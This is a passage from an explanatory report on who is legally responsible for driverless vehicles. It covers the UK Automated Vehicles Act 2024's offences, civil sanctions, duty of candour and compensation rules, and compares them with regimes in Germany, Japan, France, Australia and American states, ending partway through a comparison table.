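Under section 44, the entity is "responsible" for the van for as long as it holds that role, and the operator is also "responsible" during each journey it oversees, so the regulator doesn't have to choose one company at the outset. A separate rule covers infractions that the operator wholly caused. A fair decision will depend on the records. The van's data should show when and why it stopped, but only the control room's log can show when the alert arrived and when someone opened it. Ministers can require operators to collect and share such information, and if they didn't, that would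 leave a serious gap.

Section 58 will let police seize a vehicle with nobody in control if it is causing danger or inconvenience and they reasonably think they need to seize it to stop this. They can't use the power until ministers have made rules on what happens to a seized vehicle.

### Driving with no driver and no operator

Section 53 of the Act adds an offence to the Road Traffic Act 1988, as section 34B. It applies when a vehicle is on a road or in another public place and nobody is controlling it or in a position to do so. Anyone who uses the vehicle, or causes or permits someone else to use it, commits the offence unless an authorised driverless feature is engaged throughout that time and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The words "causes or permits" extend the offence beyond the company that runs the vehicle, and could cover a shop that knowingly sends out its deliveries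 with an unlicensed fleet.

To rely on the defence, the accused must prove that they did not know the relevant facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them. A passenger who summoned what looked like a licensed taxi would probably succeed, if calling a taxi counts as using it at all, but a fleet manager who never checked the licence probably would not.

Licensed operators may also need this defence. If ministers suspend a vehicle's authorisation, its driverless feature no longer counts as authorised for the purposes of section 34B. The suspension normally takes effect when the entity receives the notice, but the operator may be a different company with 50 vans on the road, and it can be outside the exemption without knowing it. Once it learns of the suspension, it has to stop the vans somewhere safe and can't lawfully let them drive themselves back to the depot. Ministers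 can reduce the problem by naming a later time in the notice.

A similar difficulty could arise if the software crashes while a van is empty. The exemption requires the feature to be engaged whenever nobody is in position to drive, so a crash might put a blameless operator in breach. The defence would help, and ministers could also draft each authorisation so that a feature does not count as disengaged just because it has failed.

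Section 34C creates heavier offences for cases where the vehicle hurts someone while a person is committing the basic offence. The UK Parliament set these maximum sentences:

| Offence | Maximum prison sentence | Driving ban |
|---|---|---|
| Using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight | 2 years | At the court's discretion |
| Causing serious injury by doing so | 5 years | Compulsory in most cases |
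| Causing death by doing so | Life | Compulsory in most cases |

As worded, section 34C requires the prosecution to show that the vehicle caused the death or injury while somebody was using it unlawfully, not that it drove badly. Courts have not yet had to decide what "causes" means here. The offence is severe, but it gives companies a strong reason to get a licence first. The manager of an unlicensed firm whose van kills someone could be jailed for life. Oddly, a licensed firm with a badly understaffed control room would not commit this offence even if its van killed someone, because in law its journeys were still overseen. Regulators and prosecutors using other criminal laws would have to deal with that firm.

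### Which parts are in force

The UK Parliament's text of the Act, as it stood on 11 June 2026, still marked Part 1 as "prospective". That part contains both the entity and the operator. Ministers have started with other provisions:

- On 1 January 2026 they extended the existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.
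- On 15 May 2026 they brought in most of Part 5, on permits for passenger services, and section 93, on data about local traffic rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* lists what they left out, including the civil sanctions for breaking a permit's terms.

The offence of driverless use without an operator was not among these provisions. The government aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

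A passenger-service permit is separate from an operator's licence and replaces a taxi, private hire or bus licence within a stated area. Once the Act is fully in force, a driverless taxi business will need an authorised vehicle with an entity answerable for it, a licensed operator, and either a permit or one of the older passenger licences. Permits can last up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. They are available now for trials, with or without a safety driver, and Simmons & Simmons report that applications for a government pilot scheme opened on 22 May. These early services will run before operator licensing exists, so much of passengers' protection will depend on the conditions the government puts in each permit.

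In London the government grants the permit, but only if Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, consents. As of October 2026, TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but had not given a date. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to take over the permits altogether. The committee doubted that safety figures from American cities would apply to London's more complicated roads, and pointed out that the vehicles on trial could not take wheelchairs.

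Uber and Wayve, a British driving-software company, launched London's first paid service on 3 September 2026 with a trained, licensed driver in every car. The service did not use a permit; TfL had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, as Ingham (2026) reported in August in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*. Under this type of licence, a driver must sit behind the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

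Popa says the driver is there for legal rather than technical reasons. The licence does require a driver, but the companies chose which licence to seek, and their choice doesn't show whether the cars could drive without one. A Bloomberg journalist who rode in one of the cars said the driver's hands hovered over the steering wheel. A car supervised this way is not travelling autonomously as the 2024 Act defines it, and the driver's legal position is close to that of the safety driver in the Tempe crash.

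As of 4 September, no company had completed the first stage of London's permit process. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported on 1 November that the Uber and Wayve cars still carried licensed drivers. No driverless passenger service appears to have started in London since then.

The 2027 target looks tight. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that the government would consult again in the second half of 2026, once it had drafted the detailed rules. By early December the government did not appear to have done so. It still has to hold that consultation, make the regulations, get the safety principles through Parliament and set up a licensing system. Companies will then need time to apply.

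## How a company is punished for a machine's act, and who pays the injured

When a driverless car runs a red light, no human has committed the offence, so there is no driver to fine or strip of a licence. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore treats the car's behaviour as a breach in its own right and holds a company responsible for it, usually through civil sanctions. For licensed companies, the heaviest criminal penalties are for misleading the regulator. These provisions are not yet in force, so no regulator has used them.

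### A breach without a state of mind

Under section 44(2), the regulator decides whether there was a traffic infraction by imagining a person in control of the vehicle. In section 44(3), the UK Parliament added the assumption "that nothing can be proved about the mental state" of that person.

A driver who does 37 mph in a 30 mph zone is guilty of speeding whether or not they saw the sign, so the same speed is an infraction when software is driving. Careless driving should also apply to software, because courts mainly compare the driving with that of a competent and careful driver. Pulling out in front of a motorcycle is therefore likely to remain a breach when software does it.

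Assault is different, because it requires intent or recklessness. A driver who swerves at a cyclist to frighten them may be guilty of it. If a driverless car makes the same swerve, nobody can prove what the imaginary driver intended, so the swerve does not count as an infraction by way of assault, though it probably still counts as one by way of careless or dangerous driving. This seems sensible, because the regulator doesn't have to argue about whether software can mean harm. An engineer who deliberately programmed the car to swerve at cyclists would have intent, and prosecutors could use the ordinary criminal law.

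The assumption may also remove some defences. A driver who fails to stop after an accident can escape conviction by proving that they didn't know about it. If nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's mind, that defence seems to fail, and a van that clipped a wing mirror without detecting the contact would commit an infraction by driving on. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) call the subsection "self-explanatory", but its effect on this defence is unclear.

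The method works on the roads because so many traffic rules concern only what the vehicle does. It would be less useful for AI agents, because fraud and many other offences they might appear to commit depend on intent.

### Notices and penalties

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission described how a speeding case might reach the regulator. A camera catches the car and the police write to its registered keeper, who sends back data showing that the car was driving itself. The police then pass the case to the regulator, which first asks the self-driving entity how and why the infraction happened. The entity doesn't automatically get the £130 fine that a human driver might.

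The Commissions didn't expect companies to report many infractions themselves in the early years. They thought missed signs or out-of-date maps would cause most infractions, and a company that doesn't know a speed limit has changed can't know that its cars are breaking it.

Once ministers have established what went wrong, sections 34 to 36 let them use three civil sanctions:

- A compliance notice requires a company to take steps to meet a requirement it has broken, or to make similar infractions less likely.
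- A redress notice requires it to put right or compensate for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" to road users.
- A monetary penalty notice requires it to pay a sum to the government, with a possible daily addition if it is still breaking a requirement or ignoring an earlier notice.

A compliance notice can specify a result and leave the method to the company. Five AI, a driving-software developer, had warned the Commissions that a fix ordered by the regulator might break something else in the system. The Commissions agreed that a company would usually understand its technology better than the regulator. They wanted the most serious penalties for companies that failed to respond properly to a compliance order.

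Redress notices are meant mainly for harm spread across many people. If self-driving cars kept blocking a bus lane, for example, the company might have to compensate the delayed passengers. The Commissions took the idea partly from energy regulation, where three firms agreed to pay £10.5 million into a redress fund after a power cut in August 2019.

The Department for Transport plans to try advice and warnings before any of these sanctions. If advice and warnings fail, the regulator would consider how serious the incident was, what caused it, whether it had happened before and whether the company had broken other requirements. A minor incident might lead to a compliance notice, and a serious one to a financial penalty or the suspension of the vehicle's authorisation.

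Ministers can impose all three sanctions on the self-driving entity because of an infraction alone. The operator faces them only if it has broken a requirement or, in the case of a financial penalty, ignored a notice. The entity is exempt if the operator's failure to comply with its licensing rules "wholly caused" the infraction. For example, if a van misses a stop sign because its operator ignored a rule to clean the sensors, ministers can penalise the operator for the dirty sensors but can't use these sanctions against the entity for the missed sign.

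The exception doesn't cover every mistake by the operator. If the software should have detected its dirty sensors and stopped the vehicle, the operator didn't wholly cause the infraction, and the entity can still be penalised. The entity can also be penalised if the operator's mistake broke no licensing rule, so it has an interest in how thoroughly ministers write those rules. Section 8, on withdrawing a vehicle's authorisation, has no matching exception.

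Ministers have to set a maximum penalty by regulation but have not yet chosen one. The Department for Transport described three models:

| Type of limit | Existing example |
|---|---|
| A share of turnover | 10% under the Gas Act 1986 |
| A fixed sum | £2 million for some breaches of the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 |
| Whichever of the two is higher | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under the Data Protection Act 2018 |

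The choice matters because the companies will vary widely in size. A penalty of 4% of turnover is only £40,000 for a start-up with a turnover of £1 million, and £17.5 million is trivial for a carmaker with sales of £100 billion. The third model handles both cases best, although a penalty near the maximum could bankrupt the start-up. The Act also lets ministers count the turnover of connected companies, which would stop a large group from reducing its penalties by giving the role to a small subsidiary. A company that gives up the role stays liable for what happened while it held the role, but that liability is of little use if the company has no money left.

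### The crime of misleading the regulator

The Commissions wanted companies to have a "duty of candour", which would require them to give the regulator true and complete safety information. Section 24 makes it an offence for an entity, an operator or an applicant for either role to give ministers false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information that a regulation or notice requires. The test is whether the information would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel.

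Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company knew the information was wrong, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone, including a junior engineer, commits an offence by destroying, suppressing or altering required information to keep the truth from ministers.

Section 25 creates a more serious offence when someone dies or is seriously injured. The offence applies only if the missing information pointed to a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then happened.

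| Offence | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Failing to comply with a notice demanding information or an interview | 2 years |
| Giving false safety information, or withholding or destroying it | 5 years |
| Doing so where a related incident kills or seriously injures someone | 14 years |

A company can't go to prison, so it faces an unlimited fine.

The Commissions gave an example of how close the link has to be. Suppose a company hides two tests in which its sensors performed badly at night, one involving a cyclist and the other a pedestrian. If the same weakness later causes the car to hit a tree in the dark and kill its passengers, the company should be guilty of the aggravated offence, even though neither test involved a tree. The company should not be guilty of that offence if the car kills someone in daylight, even if the regulator would have refused to approve the car if it had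 seen the results. Under the Act, the accused also has a defence if the original offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

Some companies objected to making the sentence depend on whether someone died. Five AI argued that it should reflect the risk a company created, not one unlucky outcome. This is a fair point, because two companies could tell the same lie and only one have a fatal crash. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, agreed that basing the sentence on a death was irrational but thought it part of people's "natural human moral compass". The Commissions sided with public feeling and also wanted the victim to be central to the trial, not just a factor in sentencing.

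### Which people inside the company are liable

Ministers can require a company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. Under section 26, if the company commits an offence under section 24, or the equivalent offence of failing to answer a notice, the nominated individual commits it too unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. They cannot rely on the company's own due diligence as a defence, so they could in theory be guilty when the company is not.

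Section 27 covers other senior managers, who are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it, for example by deliberately ignoring it. Wayve had pointed out to the Commissions that some of its most senior technical staff manage nobody. The Act partly deals with this by counting as a senior manager anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the relevant activities are managed, whatever their job title.

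The Commissions chose not to create an offence for junior staff who merely go along with a cover-up, because such staff may fear losing their jobs. Those who lie for gain can already be guilty of fraud.

It is less clear whether a manager could face the 14-year sentence. Sections 26 and 27 don't mention section 25, and the *Explanatory Notes* describe section 25's main offence as one committed by the company. But a manager liable under section 26 or 27 "also commits" the section 24 offence, which is the first element of section 25, and the Commissions wanted the aggravated offence to apply to such managers. Section 25 does clearly apply to an individual who personally destroys the evidence.

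### Why the information and not the driving

These are the most serious offences in the Act's new scheme for a company that has its authorisation or licence. The life sentence described earlier is for people who run driverless vehicles without one. A false test report can lead to prison and a fatal piece of driving cannot, partly because criminal negligence usually depends on a danger that somebody foresaw or should have foreseen. A mechanic who leaves the wheel nuts loose can easily foresee the result. An engineer who helps to train a driving system may know only that it will sometimes make mistakes, not which ones, and hundreds of colleagues may have worked on the same system. Almost any fatal malfunction would be a crime if that general knowledge were enough for a conviction, but if it is never enough, the law may find nobody guilty even when the company took a foolish risk.

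A false safety report is much easier to deal with, because somebody wrote it on a particular date and somebody approved it. It is also especially harmful, because the regulator relies on the company for most of its information about the vehicle. If every crash could lead to a prosecution, companies would have more reason to hide what they knew, as the American robotaxi firm Cruise did after a crash in 2023. The Commissions thought it wrong to prosecute a company for a vehicle's behaviour "simply because a human driver would be prosecuted in similar circumstances".

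The weakness of this approach is that a company can't be punished for concealing the results of a test it never ran. A firm that suspects its cars drive badly in fog might therefore choose not to test them in fog. Ministers can reduce the problem by requiring particular tests before they authorise a vehicle, but only for hazards they have anticipated.

The duty of candour also depends on what the regulator asks. The Commissions rejected a continuing duty to volunteer new safety concerns because it would be hard to say when a suspicion had become firm enough to report. Instead, they expected the regulator to ask at regular intervals and to include a general question about any other safety concerns the company knew of. Under section 24, withholding information is an offence only if a regulation or notice requires that information. A company could therefore stay silent about a new fault until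 the next request, unless ministers write a broader reporting rule.

### Whether civil penalties are enough after a death

A human driver who kills someone by driving dangerously can go to prison for life. If an authorised car drives the same way and the company has been honest with the regulator, the Act does not provide for a prosecution over the driving. The law firm DAC Beachcroft supported the aggravated offence partly because it would avoid "a radical asymmetry" between human drivers and companies. But the offence reduces that asymmetry only where the company has breached its duty of candour. The Commissions expected public concern if the only charge after a death were a "regulatory offence" that ignored the death.

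They argued for civil sanctions because criminal proceedings can be slow, expensive and uncertain, while a regulator can get a fault corrected quickly. Several of the people they consulted wanted investigations to help the whole industry learn from its failures. The Department for Transport now talks of a "learning culture", and the Act provides for separate inspectors who will look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do.

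The Commissions also wanted the regulator to be able to recommend a restorative conference, at which senior managers would meet the victim or their family to explain what had happened and how they would prevent a repeat. They cited an Australian case in which insurance managers visited Aboriginal communities to which their company had mis-sold policies, and came away ashamed. The company compensated the policyholders and set up a fund for financial education. The Act's list of sanctions doesn't include these conferences, but nothing in it seems to stop a company from agreeing to one.

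The argument about learning is strong, because correcting the software improves every car that uses it, while jailing a bad driver makes only that driver safer. It is less convincing when a company knew about a serious fault, disclosed it and kept its cars on the road anyway. Ministers could suspend the authorisation, but if they were slow to act and somebody died, the company would not have committed an information offence. Prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter, and homicide law may be their only remaining option. But the Commissions thought the homicide offences were general and uncertain and left a great deal to the jury, and they designed the information offences partly to reduce the pressure to use them.

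### What the person in the driving seat can still be guilty of

Section 47 gives a user-in-charge immunity from this punishment for the driving, but the UK Parliament marks the immunity as "prospective", so nobody can rely on it yet.

A user's immunity can continue briefly after they take over driving. If the car hands back control just before an unavoidable collision, the user is not guilty so long as they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would. They also keep the immunity if they don't respond to a transition demand and the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the lack of a response.

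Apart from unpaid tolls, the main exceptions concern things the person controls. They have no immunity for illegal parking if they choose to get out and leave the car there. They also lose it if they tamper with the car, or know that someone else has, so that it drives itself somewhere it is not authorised to drive. Section 54 adds an offence of engaging the system when the car is in an obviously dangerous state, with a maximum sentence of two years, or life if the car kills someone as a result. In a criminal trial, the person must prove they were the user-in-charge at the time, so they will depend on the car's records.

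### How an injured person gets paid

Compensation is separate from punishment and doesn't have to wait for it. According to the Department for Transport's summary of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victim if the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself. A cyclist knocked down by a self-driving car would therefore not have to work out whether a camera, a map or the software was at fault. The user-in-charge may also be able to claim, which is unusual because compulsory motor insurance doesn't normally cover a driver's own injuries.

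The insurer can then recover its money from whoever was at fault, such as another driver, through that driver's insurer, or the vehicle's producer, under product liability law. Courts may reduce a payment if the injured person contributed to the accident, for example by failing to install a software update on their own car. For victims of uninsured vehicles, the government is working with the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the industry body that pays when a driver has no insurance.

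The cyclist still has to show that the car was driving itself, and the company probably holds the data that would prove it. Lord Liddle proposed an amendment, listed in the House of Lords' *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]* (2024), that would have removed this condition. The House of Lords published another a day later, under which the vehicle would have been presumed to have caused the accident unless someone proved otherwise. Neither became part of the Act.

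Without those changes, claims will depend heavily on records. The Commissions recommended that companies keep data on collisions, and on when the system was on or off, for 39 months. This would cover the three years that people usually have to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data, so that the evidence still exists if someone claims near the deadline. The government is considering that period and a duty to share data with insurers.

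The insurer may also have trouble recovering its money. The Commissions found problems with how product liability law treats software, although they did not think Parliament had to solve them before self-driving cars arrived. The victim would still be paid, but if insurers can't recover the cost of a software fault from the company that caused it, they will probably raise vehicle owners' premiums, and the company will have less financial reason to prevent another.

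## Who answers for driverless cars in other countries

Britain will divide a driver's responsibilities between two companies once its Automated Vehicles Act is in force. Germany and Japan require a human supervisor, France makes the car's manufacturer criminally liable, and Australia plans to make one certified corporation responsible. The American states with the most driverless cars generally hold the company behind the car responsible. To see how these rules differ, suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down lorry and can pass it only by crossing a solid white line.

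### Germany: a person who can switch the car off

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since 28 July 2021, amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles on public roads. An ordinance added the details in 2022. According to the Library of Congress (2021), a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a "minimal risk state", which normally means stopping somewhere safe with its hazard lights on. The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre, such as a way round a lorry blocking its path, to a human "technical supervisor", who may be miles away. Even if the supervisor approves, the vehicle must refuse to move if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone.

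The supervisor must be a natural person, not a company (Luther, *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, 2021). This person must respond when the vehicle reports a fault, switch it off if necessary, and contact the passengers if it stops.

Lawyers disagree about how closely the supervisor must watch the vehicle. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the supervisor "must monitor the vehicle". Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving*, written before the Act passed, says permanent monitoring is not required. That reading fits the technical requirements better, because the vehicle must alert the supervisor immediately to any impairment. It also avoids much of the problem of passivity, since the supervisor responds to messages instead of watching a screen constantly.

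Germany chose a human supervisor largely because of a treaty. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and *German regulatory framework and provisions* (2024), a presentation on the law, says that Germany introduced the supervisor to comply with it. This reason has been weaker since July 2022, when an amendment began letting a country treat an automated driving system as meeting this requirement if the system complies with the country's own rules. Germany's choice is therefore not evidence that its lawmakers found people safer than companies in this role.

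The vehicle's "keeper", the person or company that runs it at their own expense, also has duties. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must protect the vehicle against hacking and provide training for the people who run it. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) note in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the Act mainly addresses keepers, and that a private person who wanted a driverless car for their own use could hardly meet the duties. In practice the keeper will usually be a business, with a job much like that of Britain's licensed operator.

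The duties are heavy even for a business. The keeper must give each vehicle a full inspection every 90 days and take it for a test drive as part of the routine checks before departure. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate because the vehicles continuously diagnose their own faults and already undergo ordinary inspections. Its objection to the test drive is reasonable, since the burden grows quickly for a large fleet. But a diagnostic system can't be relied on to find faults in itself, so some outside check seems worth keeping.

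In Germany, the keeper of a driverless car is liable to crash victims whether or not anyone was at fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in a single event. The keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The supervisor can also be liable, but only for their own mistakes. The German parliament's research service (Bundestag, 2026) describes the supervisor as a new liable party.

It is less clear whom the authorities would punish if the shuttle ran a red light without raising an alert. There is no driver, and a supervisor who had no duty to watch the road has probably done nothing wrong, so having the supervisor's name on a form doesn't help much. Officials can, however, act against the vehicle's operating permit.

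Germany is also stricter than Britain will be with people in the driving seat while the car drives itself. Under the text of its Road Traffic Act published by Haufe, a person who activates a highly or fully automated function still counts as the driver, even when not steering. They may look away from the road but must be able to take over.

### Japan: a permit for the company and a duty to watch the equipment

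Japan has allowed driverless services since 1 April 2023, under an amendment to its Road Traffic Act. A company needs permission from the prefecture's public safety commission, the body that oversees the local police. The commission must consult the mayors along the route before deciding.

The company then has to appoint a supervisor, who can ride in the vehicle or work remotely. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the driverless journey at once if it isn't. This duty is narrower and more realistic than watching the road. After a crash, the supervisor has to alert the emergency services and send a colleague to the scene. The colleague is needed because nobody in a control room can put out warning triangles or help an injured cyclist.

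In Japan, if the company or its supervisor breaks the rules, the commission can order changes, or suspend or cancel the permission. Running a driverless service without permission is punishable by up to five years in prison. Japan kept its existing rule on compensation, which makes whoever runs a vehicle for their own benefit liable for injuries unless they can prove, among other things, that they took due care.

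The first permission went to a service in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, where small carts travel slowly along a former railway line and one person oversees up to three of them. In October 2023 a cart touched a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for several months while engineers worked out why the cart's camera system had failed to recognise the bicycle. The supervisor could not have corrected that fault from the control room. It was for the system's builders to fix, and the permission scheme applies to them only through the company that runs the service.

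### France: the manufacturer in the criminal court

France places more responsibility on the car's manufacturer. An ordinance of 14 April 2021, which took full effect in September 2022, protects the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for what the car does while its automated system is in control, if they are using the system within its permitted conditions. They must still respond when the car asks them to take over.

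During those periods, the manufacturer or its legal representative is criminally liable if the car kills or injures someone through the manufacturer's fault. If the shuttle crossed the white line and killed a motorcyclist, French prosecutors could charge the manufacturer with involuntary manslaughter. In Britain, a company that had been honest with the regulator would face only civil sanctions for the same collision, unless prosecutors could charge it under the general law of homicide.

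The French rule is less tough than it sounds because it requires fault. Prosecutors must show that the manufacturer was careless or broke a safety duty, and a death alone doesn't prove either. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, compare the French, British and Singaporean approaches to criminal liability. They find negligence hard to apply to AI because developers may be unable to foresee a particular failure. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission built their offences around safety information for much the same reason.

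Giannini and Kwik also criticize the new laws for overlooking the fact that an AI producer is "not a monolithic entity". This objection applies especially to France, which has chosen the manufacturer in advance, whereas Britain will let either the carmaker or the software developer take responsibility. The French approach avoids disputes over which firm is responsible, but it may sometimes place responsibility on the firm that knows less.

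A separate part of the French scheme covers driverless shuttles and taxis. They can run only on preset routes or in preset zones, and only after an approved independent body has assessed the service's safety. Trained staff must be able to intervene remotely. The vehicle's insurer pays an injured person under a 1985 law on traffic accidents, so the person does not have to wait for a criminal trial.

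### Australia: one certified corporation

Australia's plan is the closest to Britain's, but it gives the central role to one company instead of two. The planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law would make an "automated driving system entity" responsible for a driving system throughout its life. The National Transport Commission's *The regulatory framework for automated vehicles in Australia* (2022) gives the fullest description of the framework, which federal, state and territory ministers have agreed. None of it is law yet, and details may change during drafting.

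The entity would have a general duty to keep its system safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Australia already uses this kind of duty for railways, heavy vehicles and workplaces. What counts as practicable changes with technology, so a company that met the standard in 2030 with one sensor might fail it in 2035 if its competitors had all adopted a better one.

More specific duties would support the general one. For example, the system would have to obey traffic law unless a hazard on the road made strict compliance impossible. A broken-down lorry might well count as such a hazard, in which case the Australian shuttle could cross the white line without human approval. A sensible human driver would probably do the same. The rule would also give the software more discretion than Germany allows, and a regulator would have to decide afterwards whether compliance had been impossible.

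#### Why the company has to be within reach

Many of the likely applicants are foreign, and a regulator in Canberra can do little to a firm whose staff, money and documents are all in California or Shenzhen. In a 2024 consultation with the federal transport department, the National Transport Commission therefore offered three possible rules on corporate presence:

- an Australian registered company with its centre of operations in Australia;
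- an Australian registered company, wherever it has its centre of operations;
- at a minimum, a foreign company registered to do business in Australia.

The strictest option gives the regulator the most certainty but rules out the most business models. Even an Australian company could be a small subsidiary that relies on its parent for everything, so the other certification requirements matter at least as much. Applicants would have to show that they had enough money and insurance to meet their future duties, and that they could obtain the necessary documents even if a parent company abroad held them.

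The Australian framework is clearer than the British Act about what happens when a company leaves the market. The entity would have to warn the regulator if it was at risk of insolvency. It could transfer the system to another certified company, but if none took the system on, the entity would have to switch it off. Anyone who switched it back on without authority would commit an offence. Owners could be left with an expensive car that no longer drives itself, and the commission planned to consider further consumer protection in its first review of the law.

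#### What executives would have to do

Under the British Act, most of a company's senior managers are liable only if they consented to or connived in an offence. The Australian framework would require executives to take steps such as learning about the safety of their vehicles, providing enough resources and checking that safety processes work in practice. An executive could be guilty even if the company was not, and could go to prison in the most serious cases.

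Executives would have a defence if they had reasonably relied on expert advice and had assessed it independently. An executive who simply forwarded the engineers' report to the board would have trouble using that defence. This seems to give executives a better incentive than the British rule, under which a manager who knows little may be safer than one who asks questions. The risk is that executives will produce a great deal of paperwork to show their diligence.

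#### After a violation or a crash

If a camera caught the shuttle running a red light, the authorities might first send the infringement notice to the registered owner, who could then name the entity as responsible. The new regulator would investigate whether the entity had broken its general safety duty. The regulator could issue a warning, accept a binding promise to fix the problem, suspend the system or go to court.

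Penalties would depend on how blameworthy the company was and how much risk it created, not on whether someone died, although a court could consider the harm when sentencing. Britain instead tied the penalty for its aggravated information offence to the resulting harm, despite objections from Five AI.

Ministers want existing motor accident schemes to treat injured people the same whether a human or a machine was driving. State and territory governments still have to amend those schemes, and the framework left the question of a new right to sue the entity for a later review.

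#### Where the law stands in 2026

Australian ministers originally aimed to finish the law on automated vehicles by the end of 2026, but that target is clearly no longer realistic. According to the National Transport Commission, they agreed in November 2025 to allow driverless vehicles under conditions, in selected places from 2027 and in the rest of the country later. The Australian infrastructure department says, on a web page updated after June 2026, that the law is still in development and that current laws do not allow automated vehicles on public roads outside trials. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) reported that Tesla gave 2029 as the expected date for the law in an October submission to a parliamentary inquiry, though Tesla is lobbying for faster progress and has a reason to stress the delay.

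### American states: the company as the driver

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate driving, so a robotaxi company can face different rules in each state.

Arizona requires the least in advance. Under a 2021 law, a company can run driverless vehicles after it gives the state a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that the vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. The company also acknowledges that police can cite it for violations. The state does not test the vehicles first or require a human supervisor.

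Texas has moved part of the way from this model towards licensing. Since 2017 its law has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when police or courts assess compliance with traffic law. Under a 2025 law, commercial driverless services have also needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles since May 2026. Applicants still mostly vouch for themselves, by stating that their vehicles meet the legal conditions and providing a plan for emergency crews. The main change is that the department can now suspend, restrict or withdraw a company's authorisation if its vehicles endanger the public.

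#### California's new rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted much more detailed requirements on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in (DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also submit a safety case before deploying the vehicles commercially.

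The manufacturer has to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. If local officials close off an emergency area, it must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. These limits are far easier to enforce than a general duty to respond to problems. But the 30-second rule doesn't cover alerts from the cars, so a company could comply with it and still be slow to notice a stranded vehicle.

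Until July 2026, police in California had no clear way to act when a car with nobody in it broke a traffic rule. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, they can now send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The notice carries no fine. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, told ABC7 News for *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for a few hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company" and that counting violations might be enough. He is probably right about the fine, but a count puts pressure on a company only if someone acts when it gets too high. In California, that depends on whether the DMV is willing to use its power over permits.

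#### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV used that power in November 2026, barring Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo vehicles had driven into active construction zones in May, and the company had accepted restrictions and taken corrective action. Then in November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another seemed to try to get round police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reported. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

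Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That made the freeway ban more useful, because the DMV acted on a pattern of behaviour before anyone was hurt. The ban did not affect Waymo's services on ordinary streets. Ministers in Britain will be able to impose a similar restriction by removing motorways from a vehicle's authorised domain.

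California's order didn't apply in other states. But according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company may have wanted to avoid similar orders in other states. Only a company that controlled the whole fleet could have done this. A human supervisor in San Francisco could have stopped a few cars, but couldn't have changed how the cars in Phoenix drove.

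In this case, holding one company responsible made it easy to know whom to call, but it didn't ensure that the first fix worked. Regulators and the company both knew about the problem in May, and it happened again six months later.

### A named human, one company or two

The table compares the regimes as they stood in late 2026.

| Place | Who answers | Main task during a journey | After a violation or crash | Status |
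|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Keeper, with a human supervisor; manufacturer for security | Approve unusual manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off | Keeper's insurer pays; supervisor liable for own mistakes | In force |
| Japan | Company with a permit, and its human supervisor | Check the monitoring equipment and send help | Commission can suspend or cancel the permit | In force |
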